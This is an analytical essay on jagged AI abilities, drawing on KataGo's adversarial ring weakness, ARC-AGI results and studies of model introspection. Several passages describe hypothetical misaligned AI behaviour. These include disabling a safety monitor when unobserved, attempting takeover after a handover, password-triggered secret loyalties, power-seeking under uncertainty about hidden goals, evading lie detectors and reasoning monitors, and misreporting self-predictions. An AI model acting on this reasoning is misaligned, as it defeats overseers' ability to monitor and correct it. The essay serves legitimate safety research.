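Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against anyone who uses the ring method. If one opponent in a thousand uses it, KataGo wins 98.9% of its games overall. If every opponent uses it, KataGo wins 3%, although the program hasn't changed. An average only describes performance against a particular mix of opponents, and that mix can change because players who hear about a flaw have a reason to exploit it. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence doesn't account for such changes, because it fixes the weight of every environment in advance.

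Judging a program by its worst result against all possible opponents would be too strict, because a perfect player would beat every human and every existing program. Tseng and colleagues instead propose that a robust program shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and that training an opponent to beat it should take a lot of computation. They add, more tentatively, that it should be able to overcome its weaknesses when given more time per move. None of the programs they tested was as robust as a human.

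### Whether KataGo is still superhuman at Go

The case for calling KataGo superhuman is that people normally judge Go players by their results in ordinary games, where KataGo is ahead of everyone. Researchers still use the word for Go programs. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researcher Lanctot describes how human players have improved by learning from "superhuman AI". The adversary also had an advantage that no human's opponent has ever had, since it practised for about a million games against a copy of KataGo that never learned. If someone could practise that way against a frozen copy of Shin, they might find a way to beat him too.

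The case against calling KataGo superintelligent at Go is that the aim of the game is to win, and people who know the method can beat it. Pelrine didn't need a million games to learn the method, only records of the adversary's games. Shin might have some hidden weakness, but he presumably wouldn't keep losing large groups to a trick that novices can learn to avoid. KataGo also falls short of Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency, even within Go, because a person who knows the trick can correctly predict that KataGo is about to lose in a ring position where it estimates a 99% chance of winning.

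Both arguments are sound, but they concern different tasks. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who don't know its weakness, but the versions that researchers attacked were worse than amateurs at defending rings. A tester who counts Go as one domain will probably record a superhuman score, while one who scores ring positions separately will find a failure.

Optical illusions are a similar weakness in humans. In a well-known one, two lines of equal length look unequal because arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Nearly everyone sees the difference, even people who know it isn't real. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare AI's strange mistakes to illusions because nobody concludes from illusions that humans can't see. Human and machine weaknesses may even overlap somewhat. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues, which found that subtle adversarial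 changes to images influence human as well as machine perception.

But people can measure the lines with a ruler, and once they know about an illusion they can stop trusting their eyes in that situation, as pilots do when they rely on instruments in cloud. KataGo can't correct for its weakness this way during a game, so the parallel is a better reason to call it an excellent player than to rely on it against someone who knows the trick.

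### What a board game can show about a general system

KataGo shows that a system can be far better than humans on average and still make errors that beginners would avoid. Go should have been a good setting for preventing such errors, because the rules are fixed and every practice opponent is trying to win. Tseng and colleagues therefore expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended uses. That seems likely for systems trained in a similar way, though Go also makes it unusually easy to search for flaws, because an adversary can lose thousands of games without consequence and always finds out who won.

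KataGo's failure to get rid of its weakness is poor evidence that a general system would keep a known weakness. KataGo can't read about the attack, and its network stays the same until someone retrains it. A general system could read the research, write a short program that checks the board for rings, and run it before every move.

The system would first have to notice the weakness, and KataGo stayed confident until it was too late. A system with a similar blind spot about its own goals might also be confident, and discover its mistake only from its own behavior or from other people. It might also be harder to help, because nobody can yet explain how to solve alignment, whereas anyone who understands the ring can explain it to a novice.

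A repair can also create a new flaw. Some Go positions are a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the best choice is to pass. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early, it had to move in these positions and gave its stones away. They discovered this only when another adversary beat the repaired KataGo, but not the original, by repeatedly setting up such standoffs. A general system would need to look for side effects in its own repairs. If its weakness lay in judging its own goals or its successor's, it would be using the same faulty judgement to check the repairs, unless someone else checked them too.

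## How uneven the abilities of current AI models are

Leading general AI models now solve research problems in mathematics, but in 2025 one of the best still did worse than most people at simple visual puzzles. KataGo isn't evidence of how uneven a general model's abilities are, because it only plays Go.

### How researchers measure jaggedness

Morris and colleagues measure a model's jaggedness by comparing it with people on each task in a list. The list can cover cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the work people actually use AI for. For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the human scores:

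z = (x − μ) / σ.

A model with z = 1 is one standard deviation above the average person, which puts it ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. They cap z at a limit such as 3 in both directions, so that one enormous score can't dominate the rest. The capped values make up the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index:

J = √( Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² / N ),

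where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the capped values. A perfectly smooth model has J = 0.

Their worked example compares two Google models on the AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (human average 6.24, standard deviation 3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| z for mathematics | 1.99 | 2.29 |
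| Visual puzzles (human average 64.2%, standard deviation 22.8 points) | 41% | 75% |
| z for visual puzzles | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3% of human experts at mathematics and the bottom 16% of people at the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro is above average at both, and its index is lower because it improved most where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest.

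Two tasks are too few to describe a whole model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. The result also depends on the human reference group, and people who take the AIME are already good at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and Gemini 3 Pro's index would be about 1.3 instead of 0.91. The tests also have maximum scores. A model with perfect scores on both would get z-values of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, so it would look slightly jagged despite showing no weakness on either test.

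The index could miss the weakness in the 20-domain example. Even in its weak domain, the example system is far ahead of the median person, so with ordinary adults as the baseline it might reach the cap in every domain and get an index of 0. Experts are a better baseline for finding such a weakness. A system that reaches the cap in nineteen domains and falls one standard deviation below the average expert in the twentieth has an index of 0.87. Gemini 3 Pro has a similar index but a very different profile, so anyone looking for a single serious failure needs the full profile.

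Morris and colleagues judge progress towards AGI by a model's general level of ability, not by the tasks where it is strongest. They argue that forecasters should track those strengths as well, because a very uneven system could transform parts of society long before its general level is high enough for AGI. They also suggest that such a system may be less likely to escape human control than a more even one, since it depends on people wherever it is weak. This dependence gives little protection if the system is weak only at alignment, because it can then carry out a scheme without the help that a system unable to plan would almost always need.

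### GPT-6 Astra's profile

The table shows results on several demanding tests for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The first two results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the next two from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as reported in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

| Test | Astra's result | Compared with |
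|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 98% | Other AI models |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, with 65.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games), Standard harness | 62.7% | About 500 members of the public |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | About 500 members of the public |
| Hallucination rate on a knowledge test (lower is better) | 51% | The previous model, with 92% |

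Only the ARC-AGI-3 results have a human baseline. Few mathematicians could get near 98% on Tier 4 in a reasonable time, so Astra is very probably superhuman at these problems, but the score doesn't measure its lead over humans. The MIT competition mentioned earlier doesn't help much with measuring that lead, because it used a different selection of problems. Without a human average and standard deviation for every test, nobody can calculate Astra's jaggedness index from these results.

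Small differences between published scores also mean little. According to TNW, the magazine Fortune found that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. A rival model's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

Each environment in ARC-AGI-3 is a turn-based puzzle game without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, did not select its human testers for skill at puzzles, and it reports that humans can solve all the environments. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a player who needs more actions than that scores lower.

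"Humans can solve every environment" can be true even if a typical person scores below 100%. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle in the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, and at least two solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average tester scored 48% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low estimate, and Astra's scores come from a different set of games that ARC Prize keeps private. But if 48% is roughly right, even Astra's lower score of 62.7% beats the average tester's, and it is a weakness only relative to better players or to all the testers together.

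### Whether the model fails or the software around it

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines which tools the model can use and what information it retains. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model in different harnesses. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". Its best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, at the maximum setting. The 99.9% run, which used the adapter, was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

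OpenAI had already noticed this effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing math problem, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

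The harness therefore seems to have caused the lower score. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and the human testers had no such handicap. ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and provides all the information a player needs to solve each game. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should cope with these conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. On this view, the lower score shows a real weakness at taking notes, though it matters less when the software makes notes unnecessary.

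Other software does more than preserve memory. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. The team Tufa Labs led ARC Prize's own competition at the end of June with what ARC Prize describes as a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python code. If engineers design software around one kind of puzzle, some of the ability comes from them rather than from the model.

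Sometimes the model writes the extra software itself. In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no computer to program. But nobody had to tell Astra which tools to write. A general system that wrote a program to check for rings in Go would overcome its weakness in the same way.

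A definition of superintelligence should judge the whole system, because that is what people use and what acts in the world. Testing the bare model without memory gives a poor idea of how useful or dangerous the system is. But the setup should be the same in every domain, apart from changes the system makes itself. Otherwise, engineers could build a separate harness for each domain and call the collection one superintelligence, even though it would need engineers again for the next unfamiliar task. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% score counts as its own, since the Provider Adapter preserves memory without adding knowledge of the games. A score that depends on software built specially for the puzzles wouldn't count in the same way.

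If the example system's score rises from 0.5 to 2 when its developer switches on a memory feature, the low score didn't reflect much of a weakness. But if the score rises only when alignment researchers write a new program for every problem, the system still depends on those researchers.

### Chollet's criterion and "jagged AGI"

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests, has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can still find tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and designs its tests to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that ability.

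Astra nearly closed the gap that ARC-AGI-3 measures, but ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". According to TNW, Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules, definite goals and actions with predictable results, which is rarely true of problems outside a game.

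Chollet's criterion is demanding because a single task that is easy for people but defeats AI shows that AGI hasn't arrived. Confirming that no such task exists is also hard. Strong Go programs seemed to have no weakness that a beginner could exploit until researchers trained an adversary to look for one. "Easy for people" is also imprecise. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, while the human average in Morris and colleagues' example is 64.2%.

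The criterion excludes tasks that are hard for people, as does the rule in the "Levels of AGI" framework about tasks that people can typically do. Being weak at alignment therefore wouldn't count against a system, but being weak at knowing its own goals might.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, used a looser standard in April 2025 when he suggested that two leading models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, could credibly count as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant AI that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that people often need human expertise to find out where it works. He added that he didn't really know whether the models were AGI, given the problems of defining the term.

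Chollet rejected this kind of conclusion a year later. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "does not have general intelligence" and instead has many different skills. Mollick is concerned with the effects of what a model can already do, and Chollet with whether it can learn something new as readily as a person. A model with enough separate skills could transform office work without being able to learn efficiently.

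If we extended Mollick's idea, the natural name for the example system would be "jagged superintelligence." The word "jagged" would usefully warn people that the system has a weakness. But in Mollick's description, human experts have to find out where the AI fails. In the example, they would have to judge work in nineteen domains where the system is far ahead of them, and they could reliably find its mistakes only in the twentieth.

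### Whether the gaps close or move

Several weaknesses that researchers had named and measured disappeared quickly. The table's 2025 result for ARC-AGI-2 comes from ARC Prize. The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and the latest figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the results ARC Prize published on 4 December 2026.

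| Weakness | Earlier result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 75% (Gemini 3 Pro), by January 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2, best competition entry | 24%, 2025 | 91.25%, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Below 1% (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7), spring 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra), September 2026; 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2), December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | No comparable earlier result | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra), September 2026; 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra), December 2026 |

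The competition winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), confirms the 91.25% and adds that the program ran without internet access.

ARC Prize had expected that even if AI learned to solve the games in ARC-AGI-3, it would continue to need many more actions than people. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

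The gap between the harnesses has been more persistent. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, about 30 points less than with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. Models have become better at working from only their own notes, but most of the recent success on this test still depends on software that preserves their reasoning.

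A new model can also improve at some tasks and get worse at others. TNW describes tests by Artificial Analysis in which GPT-6 Astra hallucinated much less than its predecessor and did better at long pieces of knowledge work. It did worse on a set of economically valuable tasks, and also on customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning about long texts.

GPT-6.2 Astra may have brought back an old weakness in understanding what users want. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the model's release to 17 November. Later that month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wants, a problem he had thought AI was past. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he says most of the feedback he saw was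 negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more to do to make the new models "nice to work with". In September, OpenAI had claimed that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better at understanding users' intentions.

New gaps appear partly because, when AI masters one test, researchers look for another that it can't pass. ARC Prize does this deliberately, and according to Faisal it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to measure an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. Most people also find it hard to invent things, so the next test may depart from Chollet's search for tasks that are easy for humans. If researchers need harder tasks to find a gap, gaps at easy tasks are probably becoming rarer, even if researchers can always devise new tests.

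Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might direct its own learning and remove any relative weakness. It would have to find the weakness and recognise when it had improved. Companies must do the same when they train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives feedback on its results. Metz explains that this method works well for mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong, but less well for creative writing, philosophy and some sciences.

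The ARC games also give clear scores, and competitors for the 2026 prizes could test thousands of attempts against them. The competitors' rapid progress is good evidence that developers can fix a weakness once they can measure it. It is weaker evidence that developers can make a system better at knowing its own goals, because testers often can't observe those goals directly and so may not know whether the system describes them correctly.

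## A system that is poor at knowing its own goals

Testers can't look up an AI's goals, but they can test its predictions about its own behavior. They describe a situation, ask the system how likely it is to act in a certain way, and then put copies of it in that situation to see how often they do.

### Making self-knowledge testable

A standard score for such forecasts is the mean squared error. Let pᵢ be the probability that the forecaster gives to an action in case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the system takes the action and 0 if it doesn't. The error over n cases is

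Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² / n,

and lower is better. The assistant from the earlier example puts its chance of attempting a takeover at 1%, while its overseers put it at 40%. Suppose testers give 100 copies a realistic simulation of the handover and 40 of them try to take over. The assistant's error is then about 0.39 and the overseers' is 0.24.

*Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned* counts an AI as having a goal if pursuing that goal is a good description of its behaviour, so an AI that states its goal is also predicting what it will do. An AI assistant that wants safety research to succeed should welcome a monitor that catches errors in the research. One that wants control should try to disable the monitor when it thinks nobody will notice. If an assistant says its goal is for the research to succeed and then disables the monitor, it is either mistaken about its goal or lying. A test that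 compares stated goals with behaviour can't distinguish between the two, so a low score doesn't prove that a system lacks self-knowledge.

### Two different comparisons with humans

In most domains, humans and machines can be compared on the same problem. For self-knowledge, "the same problem" can mean that each predicts its own choices, or that both predict the machine's. Suppose a system correctly predicts 80% of its own choices, people predict 70% of theirs, and overseers predict 90% of the system's. The system does better than humans on the first comparison but worse on the second.

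The overseers can study the system in ways that nobody can study a person. They can run thousands of copies, repeat a situation with one detail changed, and read the network's activations (the numbers it computes while it works). So they might make better predictions than the system because they have better access to evidence, even if they are no better at interpreting it. The score of 0.5 in the 20-domain example comes from comparing the system with its overseers, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to trust the system's account of itself.

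Testing a model's introspection requires comparing its judgments of its own state with those of another model that has the same outside information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access to its own state should judge that state better than the other model does. In one of the paper's experiments, a model writes a sentence and then judges its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Other models judge that temperature from the same prompt and sentence.

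### Misaligned without knowing it

The LessWrong essay suggests several ways an AI could be unknowingly misaligned, meaning that it is less confident than its overseers that it will behave egregiously. Developers might remove stories about AI takeovers from the training data, so that the system doesn't think of a takeover until it meets an obvious opportunity. Its behavior might change after it reflects on its values or learns how humans have treated AIs. It might also have a secret loyalty that only a password activates, and not know about it until it sees the password.

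One might expect such a system to be harmless until it discovers its goals, because it has no reason to scheme for a goal it doesn't know about. But it only has to suspect that it has one. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that it has some long-term goal that power would serve. Gaining power is worth G if it has such a goal and costs c if it doesn't. Seeking power is then worthwhile when

0.1 × G > 0.9 × c,

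so when G is more than nine times c. If behaving well in training to win a powerful position costs it nothing, even a tiny chance is enough. Power is useful for most goals, so the system doesn't need to know which one it has.

A dangerous system can also be harder to catch if it doesn't know its own goals. A lie detector is unlikely to react when the system sincerely reports that it expects to behave well, and a monitor that reads its reasoning won't find a plan the system hasn't yet formed. But such a system might also be less careful about hiding its misconduct. The essay accepts this for systems that simply cheat for reward, but notes that a system that suspects it has a hidden goal may still be careful.

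### The 4.5% estimate

The essay estimates how many misaligned AIs in the near future will be in this position by multiplying the probabilities of three conditions.

| Condition | Probability | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't learn its values from its own internal states | 25% | Experiments show some introspection, but developers may not train it, or may train against it |
| The AI can't learn its values from its past behaviour or by reasoning about future situations | 30% | AI's conceptual and moral reasoning seems to lag behind its coding; developers may limit its time to reflect |
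| Humans can discover the AI's values by experiment, but the AI can't | 60% | Overseers can block secret experiments and withhold results |

The product is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045, or 4.5% of misaligned AIs. The author calls these "very quick guesses" and expects the figure to be higher for weaker systems or if developers deliberately keep AIs uninformed.

Multiplying is valid only if each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold. An AI that is bad at introspection may well be bad at reflection too. If the second probability were 60% for such an AI, the product would be 9%.

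The last condition is hard to reconcile with the 20-domain example. A system that is twice as good as the best human group in nineteen domains, presumably including science and programming, should be able to design better tests of its own behavior than its overseers can. It would stay ignorant of its goals only if the overseers denied it the means to run those tests or the results, or if it misread evidence about itself.

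The system might also discover its goals without running tests. A commenter on the essay argues that an AGI built from a language model may reason about its goals by default and find misalignments in them. An agent on a long project has to keep asking what each step is for, which could lead it to ask why it follows its user's instructions at all. Another commenter doubts that this would be enough, because a system may understand its current character but not the many others it could shift into over a long task.

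*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a reason to expect reflection to fix only part of the problem. Accurate predictions help with almost any goal, so an AI that notices it predicts badly has a reason to improve. It has no such reason to change a goal that humans find strange, because keeping the goal helps it achieve that goal. If it wants to bake 300-metre cheesecakes, learning this about itself won't make it stop. Reflection could therefore raise the example system's score for self-knowledge without making it better aligned. Reflection could also change the system's goals, which would make a previously accurate forecast out of date.

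### What models can detect in themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict simple properties of their own answers without writing out any reasoning. These properties included an answer's second character and whether the model would choose the option that brings more wealth. The researchers then trained other models on the same facts about the first model's answers, to see whether they could predict those properties as well as the first model could.

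| Model predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than other models did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. When further training changed GPT-4o's answers, its predictions matched the new answers (35.4%) better than the old ones (21.7%), although nobody had trained it to predict the new ones.

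The advantage disappeared on tasks closer to predicting a takeover. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would give in to a user's pressure, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by briefly working out its answer internally and then identifying the property it was asked about. That could work for a single word, but it is unlikely to work for a review and even less likely to work for months of unsupervised research.

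Models can also describe tendencies that nobody has described to them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of insecure code or risky decisions without describing the pattern. The models could later describe it, for example by saying that the code they write is insecure. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), which recounts this experiment, found that this kind of self-awareness changes when researchers realign a misaligned model.

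That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about misalignment by asking a model. But Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that the model may not be examining itself. Its original training data may already link unsafe code with people's descriptions of writing dangerous code, so training on unsafe code would make those descriptions more likely too.

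Their own experiments compared what 21 open models answer about language with the probabilities that the models actually assign. For each pair of sentences, they measured how much more probable a model finds one than the other, then asked it which is grammatical. If model A introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model B:

corr(answers of A, probabilities of A) > corr(answers of A, probabilities of B).

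Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage in reporting on themselves once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were. A model's answers about grammar matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of a twin trained from a different random starting point. The same was true when the researchers asked which word better continued a text. They acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better, and judging grammar is very different from knowing one's own goals. But without their control for similarity, a match between two nearly identical models could be mistaken for introspection.

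*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025, tested introspection by changing a model's internal state. It used Claude models that newer ones have since surpassed. Lindsey recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produces and subtracted the average for other words to isolate a pattern for that concept. He added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the most effective strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

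A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. This is good evidence that the model has some access to its internal states, but the access is narrow. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed one. He also warns that models may invent details about how an injection feels.

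A model can carry information about its own state and still deny having it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of Qwen-32B, an open model. The model normally denied noticing anything, although its middle layers contained clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. A low score on an introspection test can therefore reflect what a model tends to report rather than what it detects.

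*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic introduced to general readers in *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), measures how much of its internal state a model can report. The method finds activation patterns that make a particular word more likely, now or later, across many contexts. These reportable patterns account for a median of only 6–7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept. The researchers also asked a model to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped part of its representation of that item for part of another's before it answered. Swapping the reportable part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest.

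Overseers with the right tools may therefore learn more about a system's aims than it reports. For example, the method revealed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. But these words came from the reportable part, so the model might have been able to disclose them if asked in the right way.

### Predicting what they will do

Detecting a thought is different from knowing how one will behave across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as discriminate, cheat on a test or lie under pressure, and asked the models to predict these rates. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations.

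The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with behaviour, and 0 means they don't track it at all.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Comparison without self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same model asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's own results in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, another model given the same results |
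| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, same model asked about AI agents in general |

The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. The other models' average behaviour, which involves no self-reports, predicted it better still (0.53). The models seem to have learned how AI assistants usually behave and to describe themselves accordingly. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

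Giving a model its own record didn't solve the problem, since an outside model made better use of the same record. The outside model was Claude Sonnet 4, which may simply have been a better analyst than some of the smaller models it was compared with. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models read their own histories no better than other models' histories. So the result shows only that a model has no special insight into itself, not that it is especially bad at understanding itself.

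Models may be able to notice an injected concept but not know their own tendencies because the concept is present in the activations when the model answers. A tendency to lie under pressure exists only as a pattern in what the network would do across many situations, and no single computation need represent it. If so, even a model that reports its current thoughts accurately might not be able to tell by introspection that it would take over after a handover.

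Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped with the specific kind of prediction it practised, but it also changed the behaviour. Let T(d) be how the model behaves after training on a description d. The description is accurate only if

d = T(d).

Training a model to describe its goals can change those goals. A model may still have a description that stays accurate after it is trained to give it, unlike a program that always does the opposite of what it predicts. Repeated rounds of measuring the model's goals and training it on the results might approach such a description, but after one round the model still partly describes the goals it had before training.

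The experiment has limits. The three leading models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and they reasoned only briefly or not at all. Some behaved so consistently well on the agent tests that there was little to predict, and they may have recognised that they were being tested. Blandfort and Pawar also can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting. They found no clear improvement from smaller to leading models, but their data can't rule out a small one.

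*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, judges the evidence on privileged access mixed. The evidence that models know their own future conduct is weaker. The LessWrong estimate's 25% chance of poor introspection looks too low for current models. Raising it to 90% and keeping the other two probabilities would increase the estimate from 4.5% to about 16%. However, the estimate concerns future AIs, which may introspect better.

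### How well people know themselves

Human self-knowledge is a lower standard than it may seem. In experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes. A shopper might pick an item because of where it lies on a table and sincerely credit its quality. In *The unreliability of naive introspection* (2008), Eric Schwitzgebel went further and argued that people are often wrong even about their current conscious experience.

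Models make a similar mistake. When researchers plant hints about the answer in a question, models use the hints but usually don't mention them in their written reasoning.

A good defense of introspection is that people can be wrong about why they chose something and still be right about what they are thinking. Song and colleagues point out that when someone reports thinking about dogs, others generally take the report to reflect something real. Linguists also learn a great deal about grammar by asking people which sentences sound acceptable. Song and colleagues add that people can observe some of their mental states better than others.

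But a goal that explains conduct is more like the cause of a choice than a passing thought about dogs, so this reply is weakest as a defense of introspection about goals, which is what the example system needs. People who predict their own conduct well may be relying mostly on memory. For example, someone who has lost their temper in traffic for twenty years can predict that they will do it again. An AI may lack such a record, because copies of the same model don't necessarily share memories.

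None of these studies gives people and models the same test. A fair test would ask both to predict their own choices in new situations, with the same access to their past behavior. Current models might do badly on it without doing much worse than people.

### What the definitions make of this weakness

Under an all-domains definition, whether the system counts as superintelligent depends on how it is compared with people. If Good's machine has to surpass people at predicting oneself, the system could do this better than anyone, and this domain would not keep it from being ultraintelligent. But if the activity is predicting this particular system, it fails as soon as one overseer does better. This choice does not arise under Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency, because the system fails if humans can foresee its errors, however little they know about themselves.

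The system more easily meets definitions that require it to outperform humans in nearly all domains. Its poor self-knowledge made its status doubtful under Bostrom's 1998 definition, which mentions general wisdom. But that definition compares the system with the best human brains, and few humans have had the chance to find out what they would do with enormous power. If humans would also predict their own behavior badly, the system could still have more general wisdom than they do.

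Under DeepMind's 2010 cut-off, this domain could stop counting as a weakness, as alignment could. Experts who couldn't run thousands of copies of a modern model or map its activations might predict its behavior less accurately than the model itself does, even if today's overseers predict it more accurately than the model.

The system would fail an overall definition of superintelligence only if self-knowledge had an enormous weight. That weight would be reasonable if the other nineteen abilities depended on self-knowledge, because a low score on it would then be a sign of problems in all of them.

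### Whether planning requires self-knowledge

A plan is partly a prediction of the planner's own behavior. Someone who plans to write a book in a year assumes they will still be writing in month ten. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the planner has a 95% chance of correctly predicting its own behavior at each one. If errors are independent and any error ruins the plan, the plan works about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With a 99.9% chance at each step, it works about 98% of the time. If this argument is right, a system couldn't be superhuman at long projects while being poor at predicting itself, and the 20-domain example would be incoherent.

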